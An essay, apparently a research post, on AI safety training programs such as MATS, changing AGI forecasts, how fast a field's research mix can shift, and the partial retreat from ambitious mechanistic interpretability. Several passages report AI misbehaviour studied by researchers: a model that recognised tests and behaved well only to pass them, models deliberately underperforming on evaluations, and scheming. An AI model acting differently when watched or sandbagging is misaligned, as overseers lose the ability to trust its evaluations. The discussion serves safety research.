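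This reply is strong for jobs running a research team, but much weaker for communications, advocacy or finance, where someone else decides which experiments to run. Programs have begun to add places for people in these roles, but by spring 2026 organizers expected those programs to train only about 300 that year, a small fraction of the number in research fellowships. Kidd has also said the field's growth depends on founders, field-builders and grantmakers, and that the shortage of them has produced a "highly elite set of programs and job market".

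Generalists can find it hard to get hired even when there is a shortage of them. When Coefficient Giving appealed for more grantmakers in May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander complained that organizations in the field say they desperately need people and then reject thousands of very smart applicants, which was why Alexander had stopped urging friends to apply. lukeprog answered that the foundation had successfully hired several people straight out of university, or close to it, for general grantmaking jobs, but could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them.

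## Why a cohort's agenda can outlast the strategy behind it

By the time a new researcher starts a first permanent job, the people who chose the researcher's mentor and agenda may have changed their minds about what the field needs. The summer 2026 MATS cohort is a good example of this delay because MATS published most of the program's dates, and AGI forecasts changed a lot while the cohort was applying and training.

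### From mentor to first job

MATS had settled on at least one mentor for its Summer 2026 cohort by November 24, 2025, when DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised Nanda's stream to a mailing list of mathematicians and computer scientists. Nanda recruits earlier than other mentors because about 32 candidates first go through five weeks of online training, and only some continue to the full program.

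General applications for the other streams opened a few weeks later and ran from December 16 to January 18. MATS planned to evaluate applicants until March and send offers between mid-March and early April. The main program ran from June to August, and the 6- to 12-month extension starts about two weeks after it ends, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. A fellow who takes the extension will therefore need a job between about March and September 2027, 16 to 22 months after Nanda's stream opened.

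About a quarter of fellows skip the extension and reach the job market after nine months. MATS estimates that the extension makes up around 60% of the cohort's total time in the program, which is consistent with a six-month extension. If everyone who stayed took the full year, the share would be about three-quarters.

The extension also gives fellows a reason to stay with their first agenda. It requires a strong research project and the mentor's endorsement, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for it, and about 75% of all fellows continue, which implies that nearly all fellows apply. A fellow who began to doubt the agenda in August could ask the mentor to endorse something different, and some mentors would agree, but six months or more of the fellow's income would depend on the answer.

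Mentors can change direction too, and their fellows usually change with them. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, which recruited for the previous cohort, said that Nanda's research interests had "changed a fair bit". One autumn 2026 stream studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals that it hides from its overseers. In the MATS listing, its mentors told applicants that they did not yet know exactly what the project would be in September. So MATS commits to a mentor many months ahead, but to a project much later. This flexibility is most useful when mentors have broad skills, because a mentor who has spent a decade on one theory can't offer much else.

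Since moving to three cohorts a year, MATS has been able to revise its mix of mentors about every four months. This shortens the wait between decisions but doesn't help people already in training.

### What forecasters expected along the way

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, keeps a dated record of its members' predictions. The group defines AGI more strictly than 80,000 Hours does, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives two members' median forecasts, the dates by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

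In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. Eli Lifland's was 2032, and by April it had moved earlier to 2031. Both forecasts moved later over the rest of the year. Kokotajlo's reached the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November, while Lifland's reached 2035. Greenblatt (2025) described a similar disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. AI's progress on software tasks had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without the very large jumps that some arguments had suggested were possible. In January 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", Kokotajlo's median was December 2030.

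The forecasts then reversed direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

The largest change came on November 10. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They all now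 thought that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 that was so good a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

| Date | Summer 2026 cohort | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Nanda's stream opens | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | General applications close | December 2030 | January 2035 |
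| April 2026 | Last offers go out | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Main program ends | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Extension is two months old | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all the authors) | same range |

The cohort applied when these forecasts gave their longest timelines, and most of its members will look for work after the timelines have become very short. The winter 2027 cohort is in a worse position. MATS was due to send its offers in early to mid-November, about when the new forecast came out. The program ends on April 10, 2027, and anyone who takes a full year's extension will finish in spring 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have overtaken the best human researchers by then.

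Two forecasters may not represent the whole field, and nothing suggests that MATS chose mentors by the dates they forecast. Responses to METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) collected a week later in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also varied. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, while many others remained skeptical.

Still, the longer forecasts of late 2025 now look like a mistake. In October 2026, Todd scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd's own article on AGI by 2030, once part of 80,000 Hours' guide to AI, had made the same error. If a program had responded to the mood of January 2026 by giving more places to slow, long-term research,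 its organizers would probably have regretted it by November.

### How fast the field's mix can change

A simple model can separate the delay for one cohort from the delay for the field. Suppose an agenda employs a share x of the field, and informed people now think the right share is z. The field has s staff and takes in n newcomers a year. The parameter d measures how free selectors are to depart from the present mix of agendas. If d is 0, they pick newcomers in the same proportions as existing staff, and if d is 1, they pick them in the proportions now thought right. Each year, a fraction r of existing staff retrain and spread themselves across agendas in the proportions now thought right.

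After a year, the agenda's share among existing staff is x(1 − r) + zr, and its share among newcomers is x(1 − d) + zd. Averaging the two groups by size shows that the gap between the actual and the right share, x − z, shrinks to this fraction of what it was:

(s(1 − r) + n(1 − d)) / (s + n)

Suppose the field has 1,000 staff and gains 250 newcomers in a year, which is close to McAleese's count and growth rates for the real field. Suppose also that selectors go halfway toward the right mix (d = 0.5) and nobody retrains (r = 0). The fraction of the gap left after a year is 1,125/1,250, or 0.9, so the gap shrinks by 10% a year and takes about 6.6 years to halve. If half the staff work on an agenda that should have 30% of them, 40% will still be working on it after those 6.6 years. If a tenth of the staff retrain each year, the fraction falls to 0.82 and the gap halves in about 3.5 years.

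Selectors can't fix this quickly, even if they ignore the current mix. In the same example, if no newcomers joined the oversized agenda for a year, its share would fall only from 50% to 40%.

A larger intake helps only if selectors use it. With no retraining, the years needed to halve the gap are:

| Selectors' freedom (d) | 250 newcomers per 1,000 staff | 1,000 newcomers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
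| 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 13.5 |
| 0 | never | never |

The bottom row is complete lock-in. The field could double every year and keep exactly the same proportions.

The formula also implies that growth can slow correction. The fraction of the gap that closes each year is (sr + nd)/(s + n), an average of r and d weighted by the numbers of staff and newcomers, so more newcomers speed up correction only if d is greater than r. Suppose a tenth of the staff retrain each year but selectors have almost no freedom, with d at 0.05. An intake of 250 closes 9% of the gap a year, but an intake of 1,000 closes only 7.5%, because the staff who retrain are a smaller share of the total.

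The value of d could even be negative if selectors favored an already oversized agenda by more than its share of the staff, perhaps because it had the most mentors with good references. At d = −0.2 with no retraining, the gap in the first example would grow by 4% a year, which would be both amplification and lock-in.

All the halving times assume that the intake grows in step with the field. If it stayed at 250 a year while the staff grew, the 6.6 years would become almost 13, because each cohort would be a smaller share of the field. Departures make little difference if they occur at the same rate in every agenda. If 10% of staff left each year in this way, the gap would halve in about 6 years. MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 are working in the field, so some clearly leave or never find a place. Departures would correct the mix much faster only if they came mostly from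 the oversized agenda, and the field would then also lose experienced people who might have retrained.

Nobody has measured d. It's unlikely to be zero at MATS, where oversight and control fell from around 30% of the program to 18% in about a year, if the figures Kidd gave are comparable. That large change may or may not have brought the program closer to the right mix.

In the model, a slow pipeline also looks better when opinion is unstable. Suppose people decide that an agenda deserves 20 percentage points more of the field, and a year later they change their minds. With d at 0.5 and no retraining, that year's intake shifts by 10 points but the field as a whole shifts by only 2. If the field had followed the forecasts closely through 2025 and 2026, it would have reorganized twice and ended up roughly where it started. Slow correction does harm when the reasons for an agenda have weakened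 permanently, but selectors often can't tell at the time whether the change is permanent.

### What it costs a researcher to switch

The value of r depends on how hard it is to change research direction. The best evidence comes from other sciences and suggests that changing is hard.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research and sometimes offers grants for work on particular topics, and looked at which scientists applied and how far each topic was from their usual work. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a one-standard-deviation change, which Myers called qualitatively small, at four times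 the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Redirecting established AI safety researchers probably costs far less than Myers's figure. A scientist with a laboratory has equipment, technicians and perhaps a colony of mice, all chosen for one kind of problem. Most AI safety researchers need a computer and access to models, and they can use both for the next agenda. Their employers can also reassign them, which a government agency can't do to a university professor. If redirecting each researcher did cost around $1 million, funders would do better to change the field through its intake, because the same money would pay for about 24 newcomers at MATS's estimate of $40,800 for each additional fellow.

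Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. So paying people to change direction can be worthwhile even when it's expensive.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of scientific papers and patents to see what happens to researchers' work when they change direction. They compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited before, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest away.

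People whose research is going badly may be more likely to try something new, which would make changing direction look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists who moved far from their earlier research to work on COVID also faced a penalty, despite the urgency of the subject.

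In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator for The Unjournal reviewed an earlier version of the study and praised its data, but thought it had said too little about the benefits of changing direction. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards. Someone who changes field may write two weak papers and then ten good ones, and a paper-by-paper comparison can miss that. The evaluator also questioned using journals to measure how far a researcher has moved. That method is awkward to apply to AI safety, where much of the work appears in conference papers and blog posts. A researcher who went from interpretability to evaluations would probably keep citing many of the same venues and count as having hardly moved, so we can learn little about that person from the penalty for the largest moves. That penalty would be more relevant to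 a mathematician who left agent foundations for governance.

Fellowships provide some more direct evidence, though only about newcomers. In an earlier MATS cohort, five of the eight fellows working with Nanda had started with minimal experience of interpretability, and Nanda thought they were doing fantastically. Five weeks of training and a few weeks of research had been enough to make them useful. But Nanda had chosen those eight from very many applicants. They also had much less to give up than someone with five years of papers, contacts and half-finished ideas in another agenda.

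Whether switching is worthwhile also depends on how much time is left. A researcher might produce 10 units of useful work a year in their current agenda and 15 in a better one, but only after a year of retraining in which they produce nothing. After two years, they would have produced 20 units by staying or 15 by switching. The totals are equal after three years, and switching is ahead from then on. If AGI will arrive in two years and make the work obsolete, the researcher should therefore stay with the worse agenda, but if it is ten years away, they should switch immediately.

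Shorter timelines can therefore reduce r at the same time as they change opinion about which agendas deserve people. A forecast of AGI in 2027 is a strong argument against starting slow research, but also an argument against spending 2027 learning a new field. Outsiders who saw many people still working on agendas that few would now recommend to a beginner might call it lock-in, but some of it would be a sensible response to having little time.

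### Cycles of shortage and surplus

The gap shrinks smoothly in the model, but in real labor markets with long training periods, supply can overshoot. The economist Richard Freeman described how this happens in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). When engineers are scarce, salaries are high, so many students choose engineering. Four years later they graduate together and salaries fall. New students see the low salaries and choose something else, which produces the next shortage. The cycle is called a cobweb because of the shape that prices and quantities trace on a supply and demand graph as they circle the balance point.

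AI safety programs could produce the same cycle. Suppose employers are short of 60 people who can run evaluations, and MATS adds 60 evaluations places to its next cohort. Most of those fellows will take an extension and won't look for jobs until about a year after MATS accepts them. In the meantime, MATS selects two more cohorts. If employers still report the same 60 vacancies and MATS adds 60 places each time, 180 people will arrive for 60 jobs. Other programs that interview the same employers will add more. The selectors then see a glut, cut evaluations places sharply, and create a shortage a year or so later.

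Selectors can easily avoid this mistake by subtracting the people already in training. Critics of Freeman's model made a similar point about students. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) built a model in which people choose a career by its expected lifetime rewards. In American data, they found that students responded strongly to career prospects and seemed to partly forecast demand for engineers rather than look only at current salaries. Students who look ahead will avoid a field that is about to be crowded, which weakens or ends the cycle.

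Selectors in AI safety look ahead too. MATS asked employers what they would need in two to five years, and it can count its own fellows by agenda at any time. Its training period is also much shorter than an engineering degree. However, a surplus of engineers soon shows up in salaries, which engineering students can see, while AI safety programs mostly have no such price to watch. Grant-funded nonprofits with too many applicants may reject more of them instead of cutting pay, and programs learn of this slowly, through alumni who can't find work. To spot a surplus, programs would also have to count each other's fellows, which is harder when some people attend two or three programs and the tracks have different names.

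Planning for future demand is also only as good as the forecast. If selectors had planned in January 2026 for the demand they expected in 2028, many would have relied on timelines that changed completely within the year. Engineering students have rarely faced that much uncertainty about whether their occupation will exist.

### Whether AI agents make switching cheaper

AI agents that can run experiments could shorten retraining, because much of it consists of learning tools and methods that the agents can already use. In the earlier example, switching takes three years to break even if retraining takes one year, but only nine months if agents cut retraining to three months. Across the field, if agents allowed 30% of staff to change agendas each year instead of 10%, the gap in the model would halve in about 1.7 years instead of 3.5.

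*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that AI agents can already do much of the research. In the study, agents worked as alignment researchers on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A newcomer to sycophancy research with such agents could have respectable results within weeks.

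As the title indicates, though, these were failures people had already defined and could measure. AI agents can try many methods and keep whatever improves the score. But someone first has to decide that sycophancy is worth reducing and that the score captures it. Agent foundations often has no score. Agents may therefore make it much easier to move between agendas with good measurements, such as evaluations and oversight, but do little for someone moving into a more conceptual one. Over time, this could pull people toward whatever is easiest to measure.

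Judging which research is worth doing seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The 60% score is weak evidence of skill, since someone flipping a coin would do that well about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, newer models scored near chance or below it. The human figure is not very high either, which suggests that experts often disagree about proposals and that the labels are noisy.

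If that pattern holds, agents will make the technical part of changing agendas much easier, but the rest will stay about as hard as before. A researcher moving to a new area could run its standard experiments at once but would still need months or years to learn which experiments are worth running. Researchers who already have that judgment would become more valuable in their own agenda, which would give them a reason to stay. Employers told MATS they expected a similar shift, with Connectors mattering more and Iterators less.

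The number of people in each agenda would also become a poorer guide to how much work it gets. A team leader can reassign a thousand AI agents in an afternoon, but the team's human members keep the same skills and contacts. The choice of agenda would then depend less on the intake of fellows and more on the fairly few people who direct agents and control computing budgets. Many of them will be former fellows who formed their views of what matters several years earlier.

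Making it easier to switch agendas would bring back the problem of following unstable forecasts. If 30% of staff retrained each year and selectors moved halfway toward the new opinion, a 20-point swing in opinion that lasted a year would shift the field by nearly 7 points instead of 2. The field would drop a failed agenda sooner, but it would also drop some good ones because of a forecast that lasted ten months.

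## A test case: the rise and retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a model almost completely, so that people could check whether it was planning to deceive them. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, as Wiblin noted in his introduction to a September 2025 interview with Nanda. It is a good test of lock-in because many newcomers joined it before one of its best-known leaders publicly gave up on its most ambitious aim.

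Newcomers liked mechanistic interpretability partly because they could study small models cheaply and find something new quite fast, even with no track record. In 2023, one MATS mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress. Mentors and money were also available. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on the agenda's appeal: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language models, complained that the trainees ignored mainstream venues and kept rediscovering existing methods.

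### Interpretability's share of MATS

MATS has not published a consistent series, so the table combines several kinds of count. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Cohort | Fellows | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | – | – | 6 mentors |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 20% of projects (mechanistic only) | 2 of those 6 mentors |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% of research; 37% of talks (mechanistic only) | 1 of those 6 mentors |
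| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% of research (planned) | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% of fellows | 13% of fellows ("agency" track) |
| Late 2025 | – | – | 2 mentors |
| January 2026 | – | 26% | 12% ("agency" track) |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | no separate track | at least one stream |

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, is the source of the Summer 2023 figure. It also classed a third of that cohort's projects as evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Interpretability then grew quickly. One participant later recalled that between a third and a half of all projects in the Winter 2023–24 cohort were in mechanistic interpretability. MATS's own figures support this, with 37% of that cohort's talks counted as mechanistic interpretability and 52% as interpretability of any kind. The whole first day of the closing symposium was about interpretability.

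MATS decided this was too much. In its review of the cohort, it announced that it would cut the share of mechanistic interpretability, add work on evaluations, oversight and control, and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. MATS still worried about steering the field by accident, since it had about 60 fellows and the field had only roughly 500 technical researchers.

The cut took a while to reduce the number of fellows in interpretability. When the next list of mentors came out, a reader asked why so many were still in interpretability. MATS staff replied that they planned to lower the field's share from 44% to 35% that summer. But the summer cohort was almost 50% larger, so the number of interpretability fellows would have risen slightly, from about 28 to just over 30. The number fell to 18 in the following cohort.

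MATS cut back on interpretability against the wishes of many applicants. Interpretability was still the most popular area among both prospective fellows and mentors, so at this step the pipeline dampened a trend by keeping the area smaller than demand alone would have made it.

Most of the places that interpretability lost went to similar work. Between the Winter 2023–24 and Winter 2024–25 cohorts, interpretability's share fell by 21 percentage points, while oversight and control gained 14 and evaluations gained 4. Together, the three areas made up 79% of the program both before the cut and in the plan for Summer 2024, and 77% in Winter 2024–25. By January 2026 their combined share was 71%, partly because MATS had begun to count security separately.

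The interpretability category also changed. In Summer 2025, MATS listed a project supervised by Nanda under interpretability, although it studied the sentences a model writes while reasoning and relied partly on methods that don't use the model's internals. A 2023 reader would probably not have called that mechanistic interpretability. The recovery to 26% in January 2026 therefore does not show that the original agenda had returned.

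### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would match a recognizable concept, such as "this statement is false". If they did, much other interpretability work would become easier.

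For about six months the team improved the method's scores without learning much about whether it would succeed. The main score measured how closely the rewritten activity matched the original, and nobody knew how close was close enough. The researchers then tried the features on particular tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget selected knowledge also went badly. But the method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model tracks which people and places it knows facts about.

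In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that accompanied the team's announcement, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders did well when researchers had no idea what was going on inside a model, but much simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Another is the steering vector, a fixed adjustment to that activity that pushes the model toward or away from some behavior.

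The team's favorite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior and got a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference from the model's activity. This partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The method needed only one pair of prompts and worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing.

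Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers should start from a problem that matters for AGI, find a version of it they can test on today's models, and try the simplest method first. Curiosity could still guide some projects, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and check whether it has found anything useful. Its new work includes using probes to build monitors that need little compute, studying models' written reasoning, and investigating whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused.

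This was only a partial retreat. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and says it cannot rule out success with more time and money. But it argues that one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. This argument is especially relevant to fellowships because it concerns where newcomers should go.

Shorter timelines probably did not cause the change. Forecasts of AGI had been moving later for most of 2025, and the team argued that quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away. Its main evidence was that some methods had disappointed and that newer models behaved in ways that were now worth studying directly. Such evidence is a better reason to redirect people than a forecast that may reverse within months.

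### How the change reached newcomers

Nanda's change of mind spread through the pipeline unusually fast because Nanda worked at several points in it. In September 2025, Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the agenda was probably dead. Nanda also spoke of having become "a big convert to probes", calling them simple and boring but effective. Applications for Nanda's Summer 2026 MATS stream were open by late November, and the DeepMind team published its case in December.

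Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and helped advise MATS on its choice of mentors. The MATS page for Summer 2026 describes his stream as pragmatic, with fellows free to use whatever tool suits the problem, including tools that don't examine the model's internals. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the DeepMind post, leads a second stream that compares interpretability techniques with simpler alternatives. He also interviews people from Nanda's training round whom Nanda cannot take. One person's revised opinion could therefore affect what podcast listeners consider promising, what dozens of applicants practice and what a large employer wants.

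This counts as amplification because the steps were not independent. It was probably useful, since the team had tested its old approach and reported the results, but the same connections would have spread a mistake just as quickly.

Other mentors were still recruiting newcomers to pursue the older ambition. In the same cohort, the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, was looking for mathematically strong fellows to help it develop a systematic way to explain neural networks mechanistically.

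### What became of the fellows

About 90 MATS fellows worked on interpretability in the four cohorts from Summer 2023 to Winter 2024–25, assuming the published shares of projects and research roughly match the shares of fellows. That is a lot compared with the roughly 120 staff McAleese counted at interpretability organizations in 2025. If most of those fellows were still trying to reverse-engineer models only because they had been trained to, lock-in would be a serious problem.

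No published survey tracks alumni of these training programs by research agenda. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, includes only ten respondents whose latest cohort was Winter 2023–24 or its extension. Nine of them reported working at an AI safety organization, and all ten had published something. People who are doing well are more likely to answer such surveys, and these answers don't show whether the respondents still work on interpretability.

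*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives slightly more information about the extension that followed the interpretability-heavy winter. Of the 36 fellows, 75% published results in some form, including papers, blog posts and code, and 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference. Many of the fellows therefore finished projects that could help them find their next job, whether or not research on the agenda continued.

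A few careers show how skills can carry over. Joseph Bloom worked with Nanda in the winter cohort and wrote a widely used software package for sparse autoencoders. Bloom now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team has studied how to catch models that deliberately do badly on tests, work that draws on interpretability but is much closer to evaluations. Marius Hobbhahn published on mechanistic interpretability as a fellow in 2022–23, then started Apollo Research and became a MATS mentor in evaluations.

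People also moved the other way. Jesse Hoogland joined MATS to work on deceptive AI but ended up starting a new branch of interpretability, which studies how a network's structure develops during training. Hoogland now runs Timaeus, the organization that pursues this work. These cases come from a page of alumni MATS chose to feature, so they show that such changes are possible but not how common they are.

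The same page describes a Summer 2023 fellow, Nina, whose paper on steering a language model won an award at a major conference. The paper used contrasting pairs of prompts, much like the method that later helped Anthropic. MATS supported this less resource-intensive way of working with model internals well before the DeepMind team turned to it. The interpretability places of 2023 went to work on a mixture of methods, some of which have held up much better than others.

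The DeepMind team argues that interpretability researchers are well prepared for its new problems because they know how to manipulate a model's internals and have learned to test competing explanations of strange behavior without being fooled by side effects. The team has an interest in believing this, since the claim is about its own staff. Still, the whole team changed direction together and kept its jobs, so retraining was probably easier than it would be for one person leaving a university laboratory. In the model of the field's mix, this would mean a fairly high r among interpretability researchers.

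*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on it. If that estimate is comparable with McAleese's count, roughly a quarter to a half of the people in interpretability were already working this way.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations had a very different history at MATS. A commenter counted six mentors working in or near it in an early cohort, apparently Winter 2022–23: John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Stuart Armstrong and a mentor named Gorman. In late 2025 the same commenter looked at the five mentors then listed under "agency" and found two, Richard Ngo and a mentor named Richardson, who studied what agency is and how it works. Two others worked on AI agents, and the fifth worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare.

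The total number of mentors had grown a lot, so agent foundations' share fell more steeply than its count, which went from six to two. Most of this drop doesn't show in MATS's figures, because its "agency" track covers more than agent foundations. If two-fifths of the 12% reported in January 2026 was agent foundations in the commenter's sense, its share was about 5%.

The mentor lists suggest that much of the decline happened before MATS had an adviser panel and before it cut interpretability. Of the six people the commenter named, only Wentworth and Hebbar were mentors in Summer 2023, and only Kosoy was a mentor the following winter. New mentors may have done related work, so this is not a full count.

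Rejections by MATS cannot explain all of that early loss. Kidd wrote that MATS turned down only about two people who offered to mentor in Summer 2023. Even if both worked on agent foundations, at least two of the four missing mentors had not offered.

Some of the field's main supporters were also leaving it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of this research began, ended a project that combined agent foundations with experiments. A commenter on the winter review named five people, including Hebbar, whose research they would have liked to see continue at MIRI. One of the five, Peter Barnett, moved to MIRI's new work on technical governance. Thomas Larsen studied under Wentworth and then Soares at MATS, joined MIRI, founded an advocacy group and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project. People trained in agent foundations changed direction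 too, though in these cases they seem to have left technical research more often than the interpretability fellows did.

Ngo, who still works on such questions, sees the decline as a loss of ambition. In a comment on the DeepMind Smith post, Ngo argued that much of the field now tries only to reduce risk a little at a time, whereas earlier researchers had at least known what progress on understanding intelligence would feel like. Newcomers who never meet anyone attempting this may give up on it without knowing that it was an option. Ngo also doubted that anyone could have planned great discoveries such as Newton's and Darwin's by asking what benefits they would bring within ten years.

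One reply was that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that people who think such steps can work should usually take them. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about deep truths was part of what had produced powerful AI. These replies show that many researchers left agent foundations because they had decided other work would reduce risk more, but they don't show that the field deserves only two mentors.

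### Whether the field lacks ideas or people to carry them out

The decline of conceptual work also led to an argument about what kind of newcomer MATS should look for. A participant in the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 cohorts thought the program had come to value coding and machine learning experience too much. Some fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about why AI might threaten human survival. The participant proposed a short test, taken without internet access, with questions such as why training might give an AI unpredictable preferences. The participant also suggested that someone with no technical skill who understood the problem might be more valuable than a skilled engineer who did not.

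A defender of the current approach replied that this might have been true when the field needed people to compare basic strategies, but most senior researchers now had more good ideas than they could carry out. Experiments had also become harder, because they involved complicated training setups that changed with every new generation of models. Mentors therefore preferred people who could run experiments, and the defender thought MATS should almost always defer to the mentors. The defender added that people with little interest in existential risk could build good tools for alignment research.

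Others doubted that this situation was new. One pointed out that senior researchers have had long lists of unused ideas for years, and another asked what counted as a good idea when nobody knew how to solve alignment. If mentors share most of their assumptions, a backlog of projects shows that they need more people, but not that they have chosen the right projects. The participant who remembered the interpretability boom used it as an example, and thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into mechanistic interpretability who lacked the background to judge its usefulness.

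The commenter who counted the agency mentors called the trend "ML-streetlighting", after the old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Experiments on current models give quick, clear results, so people run them whether or not such experiments can answer the most important questions. A reader had raised the same worry about the Summer 2023 cohort, in which more than half of the projects were evaluations, demonstrations or mechanistic interpretability. The reader thought half that share might be closer to right.

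Kidd answered in 2023 that MATS was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which assumes people will build advanced AI with methods broadly like today's. MATS thought that projects that often "touch reality" had the highest expected value, but it also supported fewer, more speculative projects in case the field needed a new approach.

The history of sparse autoencoders offers some support for each side. Researchers ran plenty of experiments but still fooled themselves for months because they were measuring the wrong thing. More experiments then showed them their mistake. So quick feedback helps only if someone has thought carefully about what the results should measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* takes this objection further and calls the new approach "quietly broken", since it still judges interpretability tools by a chosen metric. The DeepMind team acknowledges part of the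 danger, warning that a lie detector trained on models that openly write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception.

Evidence on coding skill is also mixed. In three cohorts, MATS found that scores on its programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of those admitted. If carrying out experiments were the main constraint, better programmers should have received higher ratings. But most people with low scores were not admitted, which could hide a relationship between scores and ratings. In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

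The defender conceded that mentors choose people who will finish the mentor's current project, while MATS should also care about what those people will do over the following ten years. MATS has so many applicants per place that it could probably ask for both skill and understanding without giving up much. The case for choosing people mainly to run experiments is also getting weaker as AI agents take over more of that work, which employers told MATS to expect.

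### Lock-in, correction or replacement

The best evidence for lock-in is how long the enthusiasm lasted. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, then called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship". According to Transformer, Hendrycks has also attributed the surge to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, newcomers spent several years on an approach whose problems experts could already see.

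Persistence alone is weak evidence, though. In 2023 it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work, and somebody had to try them. The DeepMind team says it could not have confidently decided to cut back without testing them on real tasks. Hendrycks may have been right about the result, but a sensible program would still have supported some of that research. Programs probably supported too much of it, as MATS itself concluded when interpretability reached 44%.

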